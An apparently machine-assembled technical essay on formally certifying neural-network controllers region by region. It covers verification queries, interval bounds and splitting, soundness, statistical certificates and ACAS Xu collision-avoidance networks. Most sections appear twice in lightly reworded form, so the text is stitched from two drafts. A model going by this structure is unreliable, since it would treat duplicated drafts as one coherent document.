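# Certifying neural controllers region by region, and what the proofs cost

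## What it means to certify a controller on a region of its inputs

A neural controller is a neural network that maps measurements of a system to the next control action. It might compute a turn from the distance and bearing of a nearby aircraft, or a steering command from a camera image of a taxiway. Engineers train such a network on a finite set of examples, but in operation the readings can take any value in a continuous range, and networks sometimes react badly to inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle well. More testing covers more of these inputs, but never all of them. Earlier work on certifying an airborne collision-avoidance system ran it through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that even this cannot prove that a network taking over the system's job is free of faulty behaviour.

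Formal verification proves a property of the controller for every input in a region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. A proof covering every input the controller could receive usually fails, often because the controller does misbehave on some of them. Engineers therefore divide the inputs into regions, keep those where the proof succeeds (the certified region), and handle the rest another way.

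### The verification query

The input domain is the set of readings the controller has to handle. It is usually a box, with one interval for each input variable, such as distance or angle. A property of the controller consists of a precondition, which picks out part of the domain, and a postcondition, which states which outputs are acceptable there. One property that Katz and colleagues checked has the precondition that another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and the postcondition that the network advises a strong right turn. Their network scores five possible advisories and selects the one with the lowest score, so the postcondition is four inequalities requiring "strong right" to score below each of the others.

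A verifier takes the network $N$, a box $B$ and the set of forbidden outputs, and determines whether $B$ contains an input $x$ for which $N(x)$ is forbidden. This question is called the verification query. If the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), no such input exists and the property holds on the whole box. If it is SAT (satisfiable), the property fails and the verifier returns a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

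In practice, a third outcome is that the verifier runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) on the field's annual contest, therefore defines a test instance as a precondition, a postcondition, a network and a timeout. Katz and colleagues proved one of their properties on 41 networks and got no answer on four.

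A SAT result on the whole input domain is of little use to someone building a controller, because it gives one bad input without showing whether the bad inputs fill half the domain or a small region in one corner. So it makes sense to run the query separately on many smaller boxes.

### Why the query is hard

Most of the networks in this literature have only one kind of nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the problem is linear, and linear programming can solve it quickly. But there are too many on/off patterns to check one by one. The networks that Katz and colleagues checked have 300 ReLUs each, which makes $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

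Katz and colleagues gave a proof that the query is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This places it in a large family of problems where checking a proposed solution is easy, but where nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each containing three yes/no variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. For a clause whose three entries have the values $q_1, q_2, q_3$ (each 0 or 1), a single ReLU computes

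$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. Add up these clause outputs and ask whether the sum can reach the number of clauses: that is a verification query, and its answer solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both directions of this proof, one of them in the handling of inputs that lie strictly between 0 and 1. They repaired the gaps and confirmed the result. They also showed how little it takes to make the problem hard: one hidden layer and one output are enough. On the other hand, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the query is solvable in polynomial time, so the difficulty really does come from the on/off choices. (Listing all the safe regions of a domain is harder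 still, namely #P-hard.)

Certificates are statements about worst cases. Katz and colleagues often found that once their solver had fixed about a tenth of the ReLUs, those choices determined all the others.

### Interval bounds and splitting

Many verifiers compute bounds instead of enumerating patterns. They go through the network layer by layer and compute, for each unit, an interval guaranteed to contain every value the unit can take when the input is in the box. If the output interval contains no forbidden values, the box is safe. Otherwise, there may be a real violation, or the interval may be too wide, so the verifier splits the box and tries again on the parts.

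A small example shows both the method and its waste. Take a controller with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.3,$$

and count the output as safe if $y > 0$. On this domain both ReLUs are always on, so $y$ is just $x - 0.3$, and the controller is safe exactly when $x > 0.3$. Now suppose the verifier skips that simplification and bounds each ReLU term by itself. On an interval $[a, b]$ the first term lies between $2a$ and $2b$ and the second between $a$ and $b$, which gives

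$$2a - b - 0.3 \;\le\; y \;\le\; 2b - a - 0.3.$$

On all of $[0, 1]$ the bounds are −1.3 and 1.7, but the true range is −0.3 to 0.7. The bounds are loose because the calculation allows $x$ to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

If the lower bound is above 0, the verifier certifies the interval. If the upper bound is at or below 0, every input in the interval fails, and the verifier refutes the interval. Otherwise the interval is undecided, and the verifier splits it in half.

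| Interval width | Certified | Refuted | Undecided | Intervals checked so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| 1/4 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 7 |
| 1/8 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 13 |
| 1/16 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 19 |

The interval $[0.375, 0.5]$ is typical. Every input in it is safe, but its lower bound is −0.05, so it stays undecided. Halving it gives two parts with lower bounds of 0.0125 and 0.075, and both pass.

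The undecided intervals are all near $x = 0.3$, and this follows from the formula. For an interval of width $w = b - a$, the lower bound is $(a - 0.3) - w$, which is the true minimum minus $w$, and the upper bound is the true maximum plus $w$. An interval can therefore stay undecided only if its true outputs come within $w$ of zero. From width 1/4 downward, only three intervals do, the one that contains 0.3 and its neighbour on each side. Each further round takes six checks and halves the undecided share, so 49 checks in total bring it below 1%. The share never reaches zero, because the interval around 0.3 contains both safe and unsafe inputs however small it gets. With two or more inputs, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and the number of undecided boxes grows with each round.

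A real tool would do somewhat better than this. It would run the network at a point in each undecided interval, which would sometimes reveal a violation, and it would use better bounds. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, carries linear functions of the input through the network instead of intervals alone. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool proves $F(x) > 0$ on a box by finding a linear function that lies below $F$ everywhere on the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, because each input can be set to whichever end of its interval makes its term smaller. If the minimum is positive, the box passes, and if the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the box. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once. In the example above, the linear bound would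 be $x - 0.3$ itself. Reaching width 1/16 would then take nine checks instead of 19 and leave one interval undecided instead of three.

Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, measured how much combining linear bounds with well-chosen splits tightens the estimate of a network's possible outputs. They gave each method two seconds to enclose the outputs of a small random network with two inputs and 50 hidden units. Their method always splits the input box that currently pushes the enclosure furthest out. With 280 boxes, it overestimated the true area by 1.8%, an error about 95% lower than that of the best earlier splitting method, which used plain intervals. They also note that splitting is promising mainly where few inputs are uncertain, as in many control systems but not in image classifiers.

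Halving one input at a time can also fail to finish. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, demonstrate this on a network that computes the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. The output cannot exceed 1, but plain intervals give an upper bound of 2, and linear expressions improve it to 1.5. After the range of $x$ is halved $n$ times, the upper bound on the piece next to $x = 1$ is $1 + 1/(2^n + 1)$, which gives 1.33, 1.2 and 1.11 for the first three halvings and never reaches 1. Halving $y$ as well does not solve the problem, because the second ReLU switches on along the diagonal $x = y$, which boxes with sides parallel to the axes cannot follow. One cut along the diagonal makes that ReLU linear on both sides, and Hjort and Rezine's tool finishes after this single split.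 On a standard set of collision-avoidance networks, it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than a tool that halves one input at a time. The example is extreme because the property holds with no margin. If the limit were 1.01, seven halvings of $x$ would be enough to prove the property on that piece.

Whatever the method, some of the domain usually stays uncertified, and the running system still needs an action when an input falls there. A *fallback* is a trusted component that supplies the action where the network is not certified. A *shield* is a fallback that checks each proposed action at run time and replaces it if it breaks the specification. A *membership test* is the run-time check of whether the current input lies in the certified region. For a single box, it takes two comparisons per input variable. The percentages in the table measure certified volume, which is the share of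 the domain that is certified, and not how often the fallback has to act. A system that spends most of its time near $x = 0.3$ would be outside the certified region far more often than 37.5% of the time.

### Sound, complete, and correct in practice

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a box that contains a violation. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns either a proof or a counterexample. Splitting with interval bounds is sound because the bounds always contain the true outputs, but the diagonal example shows that it is not complete. Katz and colleagues' procedure is both sound and complete, because in the worst case it tries every one of the finitely many on/off patterns.

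Even a complete verifier can fail to answer a query when time is limited. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries (about 5%) ended without an answer.

Soundness matters more for safety, but it is a property of an algorithm, and the program engineers run may not implement that algorithm correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen competing tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample on the main set of benchmarks. The winner had one and solved 3,164 instances, while the fourth-place tool had 94 and solved 2,637. These counts include both wrong proofs and faulty or missing counterexamples, so they don't show how often tools certify unsafe boxes, but they are reason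 enough to run a second verifier. Wrong SAT answers are easier to catch, because anyone can check a SAT answer by feeding the counterexample to the network. An UNSAT answer usually comes with nothing comparable, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs of UNSAT as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Proofs, statistical certificates and tests

Papers on learned controllers use words like "certified" and "guaranteed" for rather different things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

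A sound proof covers every input in the region. The 62.5% in the example is certified in this sense, so it can be wrong only if the verifier has a bug or the proof's assumptions don't match reality.

A statistical certificate comes from sampling. Suppose an engineer fixes a region, draws $n$ inputs from it independently at random, and finds that all of them are safe. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the region were unsafe, the probability of this result would be below $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 6,905, that probability is just under 0.1%, so the engineer can state with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of the region is unsafe. This method is attractive because $n$ does not depend on the size of the network or how many inputs it has. But the certified region may still contain unsafe inputs, and the "fraction" refers to the distribution the engineer sampled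 from. The certificate therefore gives no protection if normal operation repeatedly brings the system into the unsafe 0.1%.

A test result covers only the inputs someone tried. In the example above, where inputs up to 0.3 are unsafe, a hundred random tests of the region from 0.29 to 1 all pass about 24% of the time. A search that reports "safe" whenever it has found no violation is therefore unsound, however clever the search is. The 1.5 million simulated encounters could in principle support a statistical certificate, though not a proof. If they were independent draws from the encounters that aircraft really meet, and every one went well, the failure rate would be below about five in a million with 99.9% confidence.

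### One step and the whole run

All the properties so far are one-step properties, which constrain the network's output for a given input but not what the system does next. An aircraft whose controller always advises a strong right turn when it should might still collide with another aircraft, because the turn came too late or the other aircraft turned the same way. A closed-loop property constrains the whole trajectory that the controller and the physical system produce together, such as requiring that two aircraft never come within a certain distance of each other or that a robot arm settles at its target.

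Li and colleagues write such a system as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$, where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\pi$ is the controller and $f$ describes the physics. A verifier can bound this combined function just as it bounds a network. It starts from a box of initial states, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from each new box.

Errors in the bounds compound from one step to the next. Suppose the controller applies $u = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the next state is $x + u$. A positive state then halves at every step, so from $[0, 1]$ the true range shrinks to $[0, 0.5]$, $[0, 0.25]$ and $[0, 0.125]$. Interval bounds that treat $x$ and $u$ separately give $[-0.5, 1]$, $[-1, 1]$ and $[-1.5, 1]$. The bounds grow even though the system converges, because each later step starts from an interval that includes states the system can never reach.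 Closed-loop proofs therefore need tighter bounds and finer splits than one-step proofs about the same network. The alternative is to find a quantity that provably decreases at every step, which removes the need to follow the trajectories.

### What a certificate depends on

A certificate for a region is a theorem with hypotheses, and it is easy to lose track of them.

The theorem applies to one network with one set of weights. Retraining or compressing the network produces a different function, which needs a new proof. The theorem also covers only the stated domain, so if the box assumes speeds up to some maximum, the certificate doesn't apply to anything faster.

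The value of a proof also depends on choosing the right property. Katz and colleagues checked a rule about when "clear of conflict" may be the worst-scoring advisory, and found that 35 of 36 networks broke it. On inspection, the violations were acceptable, because the networks lean towards repeating their previous advisory and the rule had not allowed for that. This property was too strict, which only wasted some effort, but one that was too lax would have been proved with no warning that anything was wrong.

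For a controller that steers from camera images, a box over pixel values is nearly meaningless, because most combinations of pixels are not pictures of anything. One of the competition's benchmarks, for an aircraft that taxis by camera, therefore places a generative network in front of the controller as a sensor model. This network produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two additional inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs, few enough for box-splitting. But the proof covers only images that the generative network can produce, so the certificate does not apply if the real camera delivers something else, perhaps after rain.

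The last dependency is the arithmetic. Verifiers model networks in exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can give 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can bound the real-number network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. The paper also presents networks that detect the machine's precision or order of operations and change their behaviour in response, and all the verifiers tested were vulnerable. Building such a network takes a deliberate attacker. For an honestly trained controller, I expect rounding to matter mainly where the output is extremely close to the limit, and proving a slightly stricter postcondition should cover many of these cases.

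## What it means to certify a controller on a region of its inputs

A neural controller is a neural network that maps measurements of a system to the next control action. For example, it might compute a turn from the distance and bearing of a nearby aircraft, or a steering command from a camera image of a taxiway. Engineers train the network on a finite set of examples, but in operation the readings can take any value in a continuous range, and networks sometimes react badly to inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle well. More testing reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Earlier certification work on an airborne collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that even this many simulations cannot prove that a network replacing the system is free of faulty behaviour.

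Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. A proof covering all possible inputs usually fails, often because the controller does violate the property on some of them. Engineers therefore divide the inputs into regions, keep those where the proof succeeds (together called the certified region), and handle the rest another way.

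### The verification query

The input domain is the set of readings the controller has to handle, usually a box with one interval per input variable. A property of the controller consists of a precondition, which picks out part of the domain, and a postcondition, which specifies the acceptable outputs there. In one property that Katz and colleagues checked, the precondition is that another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and the postcondition is that the network advises a strong right turn. Their network scores five possible advisories and issues the one with the lowest score, so the postcondition consists of four inequalities requiring "strong right" to score below each of the others.

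A verifier takes the network $N$, a box $B$ and the set of forbidden outputs, and determines whether $B$ contains an input $x$ for which $N(x)$ is forbidden. This question is called the verification query. If the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), no such input exists and the property holds on the whole box. If the answer is SAT (satisfiable), the property fails, and the verifier returns such an input as a counterexample.

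In practice, the verifier may also run out of time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's annual contest, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) therefore define a test instance as a precondition, a postcondition, a network and a timeout. Katz and colleagues proved one of their properties on 41 networks and got no answer on four.

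A SAT result on the whole input domain is of little use to someone building a controller, because it provides one bad input without showing whether the bad inputs fill half the domain or a sliver in one corner. So it makes sense to run the query separately on many smaller boxes.

### Why the query is hard

In most of the networks in this literature, the only nonlinear part is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. It passes a positive number through unchanged (on) and turns a negative one into zero (off). Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the rest of the problem is linear, and linear programming settles the query quickly. But there are too many on/off patterns to check one by one. The networks that Katz and colleagues checked have 300 ReLUs each, which makes $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

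Katz and colleagues gave a proof that the query is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This places it in a large family of problems where checking a proposed solution is easy, but where nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each containing three yes/no variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. For a clause whose three entries have the values $q_1, q_2, q_3$ (each 0 or 1), a single ReLU computes

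$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. Add up these clause outputs and ask whether the sum can reach the number of clauses: that is a verification query, and its answer solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both directions of this proof, one of them in the way it makes real-valued inputs stand for yes and no. They repaired the gaps and confirmed the result. They also showed how little it takes to make the problem hard: one hidden layer and one output are enough. On the other hand, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the query is solvable in polynomial time, so the difficulty really does come from the on/off choices. (Listing all the safe regions of a domain is harder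 still, namely #P-hard.)

These are worst-case statements. Katz and colleagues found that once their solver had fixed about a tenth of the ReLUs, all the others were often determined as a result.

### Interval bounds and splitting

Many verifiers compute bounds instead of enumerating patterns. They pass the whole box through the network layer by layer, computing for each unit an interval guaranteed to contain every value it can take. If the output interval contains no forbidden values, the box is safe. Otherwise, there may be a real violation, or the interval may be too wide, so the verifier splits the box and tries again on the parts.

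A small example shows both the method and its waste. Take a controller with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.3,$$

and count the output as safe if $y > 0$. On this domain $y$ is just $x - 0.3$, because neither ReLU ever cuts anything off, and the controller is safe exactly when $x > 0.3$. Now suppose the verifier skips that simplification and bounds each ReLU term by itself. On an interval $[a, b]$ the first term lies between $2a$ and $2b$ and the second between $a$ and $b$, which gives

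$$2a - b - 0.3 \;\le\; y \;\le\; 2b - a - 0.3.$$

On all of $[0, 1]$ the bounds are −1.3 and 1.7, but the true range is −0.3 to 0.7. The bounds are loose because the calculation allows $x$ to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

If the lower bound is above 0, the verifier certifies the interval. If the upper bound is at or below 0, every input in the interval fails, and the verifier marks it as refuted. Otherwise the interval is undecided, and the verifier halves it.

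| Interval width | Certified | Refuted | Undecided | Intervals checked so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| 1/4 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 7 |
| 1/8 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 13 |
| 1/16 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 19 |

The interval $[0.375, 0.5]$ is typical. Every input in it is safe, but the lower bound over it is −0.05, so it stays undecided. Halving it once more gives two parts with lower bounds of 0.0125 and 0.075, and both pass.

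The undecided intervals sit around $x = 0.3$. For an interval of width $w = b - a$, the lower bound is $(a - 0.3) - w$, which is the true minimum less $w$, and the upper bound is the true maximum plus $w$. An interval can therefore stay undecided only if its true outputs come within $w$ of zero. From width 1/4 downward, this leaves exactly three intervals: the one that contains 0.3 and its neighbour on each side. Each further round takes six checks and halves the undecided share, which falls below 1% after 49 checks in total. The share never reaches zero, because the interval around 0.3 contains both safe and unsafe inputs however small it gets. With two or more inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is a curve or a surface, and the number of undecided boxes grows each round instead of staying at three.

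A real tool would do somewhat better than this. It would run the network at a point in each undecided interval, which would sometimes find a violation directly, and it would use better bounds. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, carries linear functions of the input through the network rather than intervals. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool proves $F(x) > 0$ on a box by finding a linear function that lies below $F$ everywhere on the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, because each input can be set to whichever end of its interval makes its term smaller. If the minimum is positive, the box passes, and if the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the box. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously. In the example above, the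 linear bound would be $x - 0.3$ itself. Reaching width 1/16 would then take nine checks instead of 19 and leave one interval undecided instead of three.

In *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, Everett, Habibi and How (2020) measured how accurate linear bounds are when combined with well-chosen splits. They gave each method two seconds to enclose the possible outputs of a small random network with two inputs and 50 hidden units. Their method always splits the box that currently extends the enclosure furthest. With 280 boxes it overestimated the true area by 1.8%, an error about 95% lower than that of the best earlier splitting method, which used plain intervals. They consider splitting most promising where few inputs are uncertain, as in many control systems.

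Halving one input at a time can also fail to prove a true property, however many times it is repeated. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) demonstrates this on a network that computes the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. The output cannot exceed 1, but plain intervals give an upper bound of 2, and linear expressions improve it only to 1.5. After $n$ halvings of the range of $x$, the upper bound on the piece next to $x = 1$ is $1 + 1/(2^n + 1)$, which is always above 1. Halving $y$ as well does not help, because the ReLU of $y - x$ switches on along the diagonal $x = y$, and boxes with sides parallel to the axes cannot follow a diagonal. One cut along the diagonal makes that ReLU linear on both sides, and Hjort and Rezine's method then finishes without further splits. On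 a standard set of collision-avoidance networks, the method needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than a tool that halves one input at a time. The two-number example is extreme because the property holds with no margin. If the limit had been 1.01, seven halvings of $x$ would have been enough for that piece.

Whatever the method, some of the domain usually stays uncertified, and the system still needs an action when an input falls there. A *fallback* is a trusted component that supplies the action outside the certified region. A *shield* is a fallback that checks each proposed action at run time and replaces it if it breaks the specification. A *membership test* checks at run time whether the current input lies in the certified region. For a single box, it takes two comparisons per input variable. The percentages in the table measure certified volume, the share of the domain that is certified,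 so they don't determine how often the fallback has to act. A system that spends most of its time near $x = 0.3$ would be outside the certified region most of the time.

### Sound, complete, and correct in practice

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a box that contains a violation. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Splitting with interval bounds is sound because the bounds always contain the true outputs, but the diagonal example shows that it is not complete. Katz and colleagues' procedure is both sound and complete, because in the worst case it tries every one of the finitely many on/off patterns.

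Even a complete verifier can leave queries undecided when its time is limited. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers that he had trained for certifiable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, it left 2,994 of them, about 5%, undecided.

Soundness matters more for safety, but it is a claim about an algorithm, and engineers run a program. Katz and colleagues' program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they leave soundness under rounding to later work. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen competing tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample on the main set of benchmarks. The winner had one and solved 3,164 instances, while the fourth-place tool had 94 and solved 2,637. These counts combine wrong proofs with faulty counterexamples,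 so they do not show how often tools certify unsafe boxes, but they are reason enough to run a second verifier. A wrong SAT answer is easier to catch than a wrong UNSAT answer, because anyone can check a SAT answer by feeding the counterexample to the network. An UNSAT answer usually comes with no comparable evidence, and the organisers name proofs of UNSAT as a longer-term goal for the competition.

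### Proofs, statistical certificates and tests

Engineers use the word "guarantee" for results of quite different strength. A sound proof covers every input in the region. The 62.5% in the example is certified in this sense, so it can be wrong only if the verifier has a bug or the proof's assumptions don't match reality.

A statistical certificate comes from sampling. Suppose an engineer fixes a region, draws $n$ inputs from it independently at random, and finds that all of them are safe. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the region were unsafe, the probability of this result would be below $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 6,905, this bound is just under 0.1%, so the engineer can state with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of the region is unsafe. An advantage of this method is that $n$ does not depend on the size of the network or the number of input variables.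 But the certified region may still contain unsafe inputs, and the fraction is measured under the distribution the engineer sampled from. If normal operation repeatedly brings the system to those unsafe inputs, the certificate offers no protection.

Testing shows only how a controller behaves on the inputs tried. For the region from 0.29 to 1 in the example above, where inputs up to 0.3 are unsafe, a hundred random tests all pass about 24% of the time. A search that reports "safe" whenever it has found no violation is therefore unsound, however clever the search is. The 1.5 million simulated encounters could in principle support a statistical certificate, but not a proof. If they were independent draws from the encounters that aircraft really meet, and all of them went well, the failure rate would be below about five in a million with 99.9% confidence.

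### One step and the whole run

All the properties so far are one-step properties, which constrain the network's output for a given input but not what the system does next. An aircraft might still collide with another even if its controller always advises a strong right turn when it should, because the turn might come too late or the other aircraft might also change course. A closed-loop property constrains the whole trajectory that the controller and the physical system produce together, for example by requiring that the aircraft never come within a certain distance of each other or that the robot arm settles at its target.

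Li and colleagues write such a system as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$, where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\pi$ is the controller and $f$ describes the physics. A verifier can bound this combined function just as it bounds a network. It starts from a box of initial states, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats the step from that new box.

Errors in the bounds compound from step to step. Suppose the controller applies $u = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the next state is $x + u$. A positive state then halves at every step, so from $[0, 1]$ the true range shrinks to $[0, 0.5]$, $[0, 0.25]$ and $[0, 0.125]$. Interval bounds that treat $x$ and $u$ separately give $[-0.5, 1]$, $[-1, 1]$ and $[-1.5, 1]$. These bounds grow even though the system converges, because each step starts from a box that includes states the system can never reach. Closed-loop proofs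 that propagate bounds this way therefore tend to need tighter bounds and finer splits than one-step proofs about the same network. The alternative is to find a quantity that provably decreases at every step, so that the proof doesn't have to follow the trajectories.

### What a certificate depends on

A certificate for a region is a theorem that depends on assumptions, which are easy to forget. It applies only to a network with specific weights. Retraining or compressing the network produces a different function, which needs a new proof. The certificate also covers only inputs in the stated region. If that region includes speeds up to some maximum, the certificate does not cover faster speeds.

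A certificate's value also depends on whether someone chose the right property. Katz and colleagues checked the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and found that 35 of 36 networks violated it. The violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which the property did not allow for. The property was too strict, so the mistake only wasted some effort. If it had been too lax, the proofs would have succeeded and nothing would have revealed the mistake.

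A certificate also depends on the sensor model. For a controller that steers from camera images, a box over pixel values is nearly meaningless, because most combinations of pixels are not pictures of anything. One of the competition's benchmarks, for an aircraft that taxis by camera, deals with this by placing a generative network in front of the controller. The generative network produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two additional inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, few enough for box-splitting. But the proof covers only images that the generative network can produce, so it does not apply if the real camera delivers something else, perhaps after rain.

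Verifiers usually analyse a network in real-number arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can bound the real-number network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. They also built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations on the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to this. An attacker would have to build such a network deliberately. For an honestly trained controller, rounding probably matters mainly where the output is extremely close to the limit, and proving a slightly stricter postcondition should cover much of that. The competition's organisers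 met the same problem when judging counterexamples. In 2026 they let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it violated the property with no tolerance on one fixed software version. A counterexample that missed by no more than $10^{-4}$ on the output still earned its tool full points but could not count against another tool's proof.

A certificate in this mathematical sense is not a regulator's approval. Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, contributed a benchmark of networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Its engineers describe checking a trained model's correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards demonstrating that the model has no unintended functions. The authorities want to see that demonstration, along with high-assurance design methods, before they approve a safety-critical product.

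## Aircraft collision avoidance with a lookup table behind the network

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu is unusual among neural controllers because it has a full specification. Its designers computed the best advisory for every point on a grid of encounters and stored them in lookup tables, so a network only has to reproduce those tables in less memory. Engineers can therefore compare the network with the tables across the whole domain and keep the original entries on board wherever the network differs from them.

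### The tables and the 45 networks

ACAS Xu issues one advisory per second, based on seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five horizontal advisories are "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft carry on, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

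The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and bad outcomes carry a penalty. Solving the model gives the expected penalty of every advisory in every state, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has 10 values for the vertical time, 41 for the distance, 39 for each angle and 12 for each speed, so it covers almost 90 million states. It takes up 944 MB.

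*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's raw output takes hundreds of gigabytes, and that the horizontal logic still exceeds 2 GB at a resolution about 180 times coarser. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

The proposed replacement is a set of 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Each has about 13,300 parameters, which take up 53 KB at four bytes each, so all 45 networks take up 2.4 MB. Pagetti (2023) reports a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB. The networks have since become a common test case for verifiers and sampling tools such as ε-ProVe.

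The networks are much less accurate when the table advises a turn, which is when accuracy matters most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, point by point. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the turn entries. Average accuracy hides this difference because most of the table is "clear of conflict". *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) found that this is true of 95% of the entries beyond 10,000 feet. It also found that the table's costs jump from 0 to 15,000 at ranges below 5,000 feet, and such a steep step is hard to reproduce with a small network.

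### What a list of properties leaves out

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 networks and checked most of the properties on only some of the networks. Such properties usually apply to only a narrow range of inputs. For example, Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh, which requires "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder approaches from behind. Its limits on the two angles allow only about one part in 33,000 of the possible angle combinations. Ten or eleven such regions cover almost none of the domain, so a network could satisfy every property and still give a wrong advisory nearly anywhere else.

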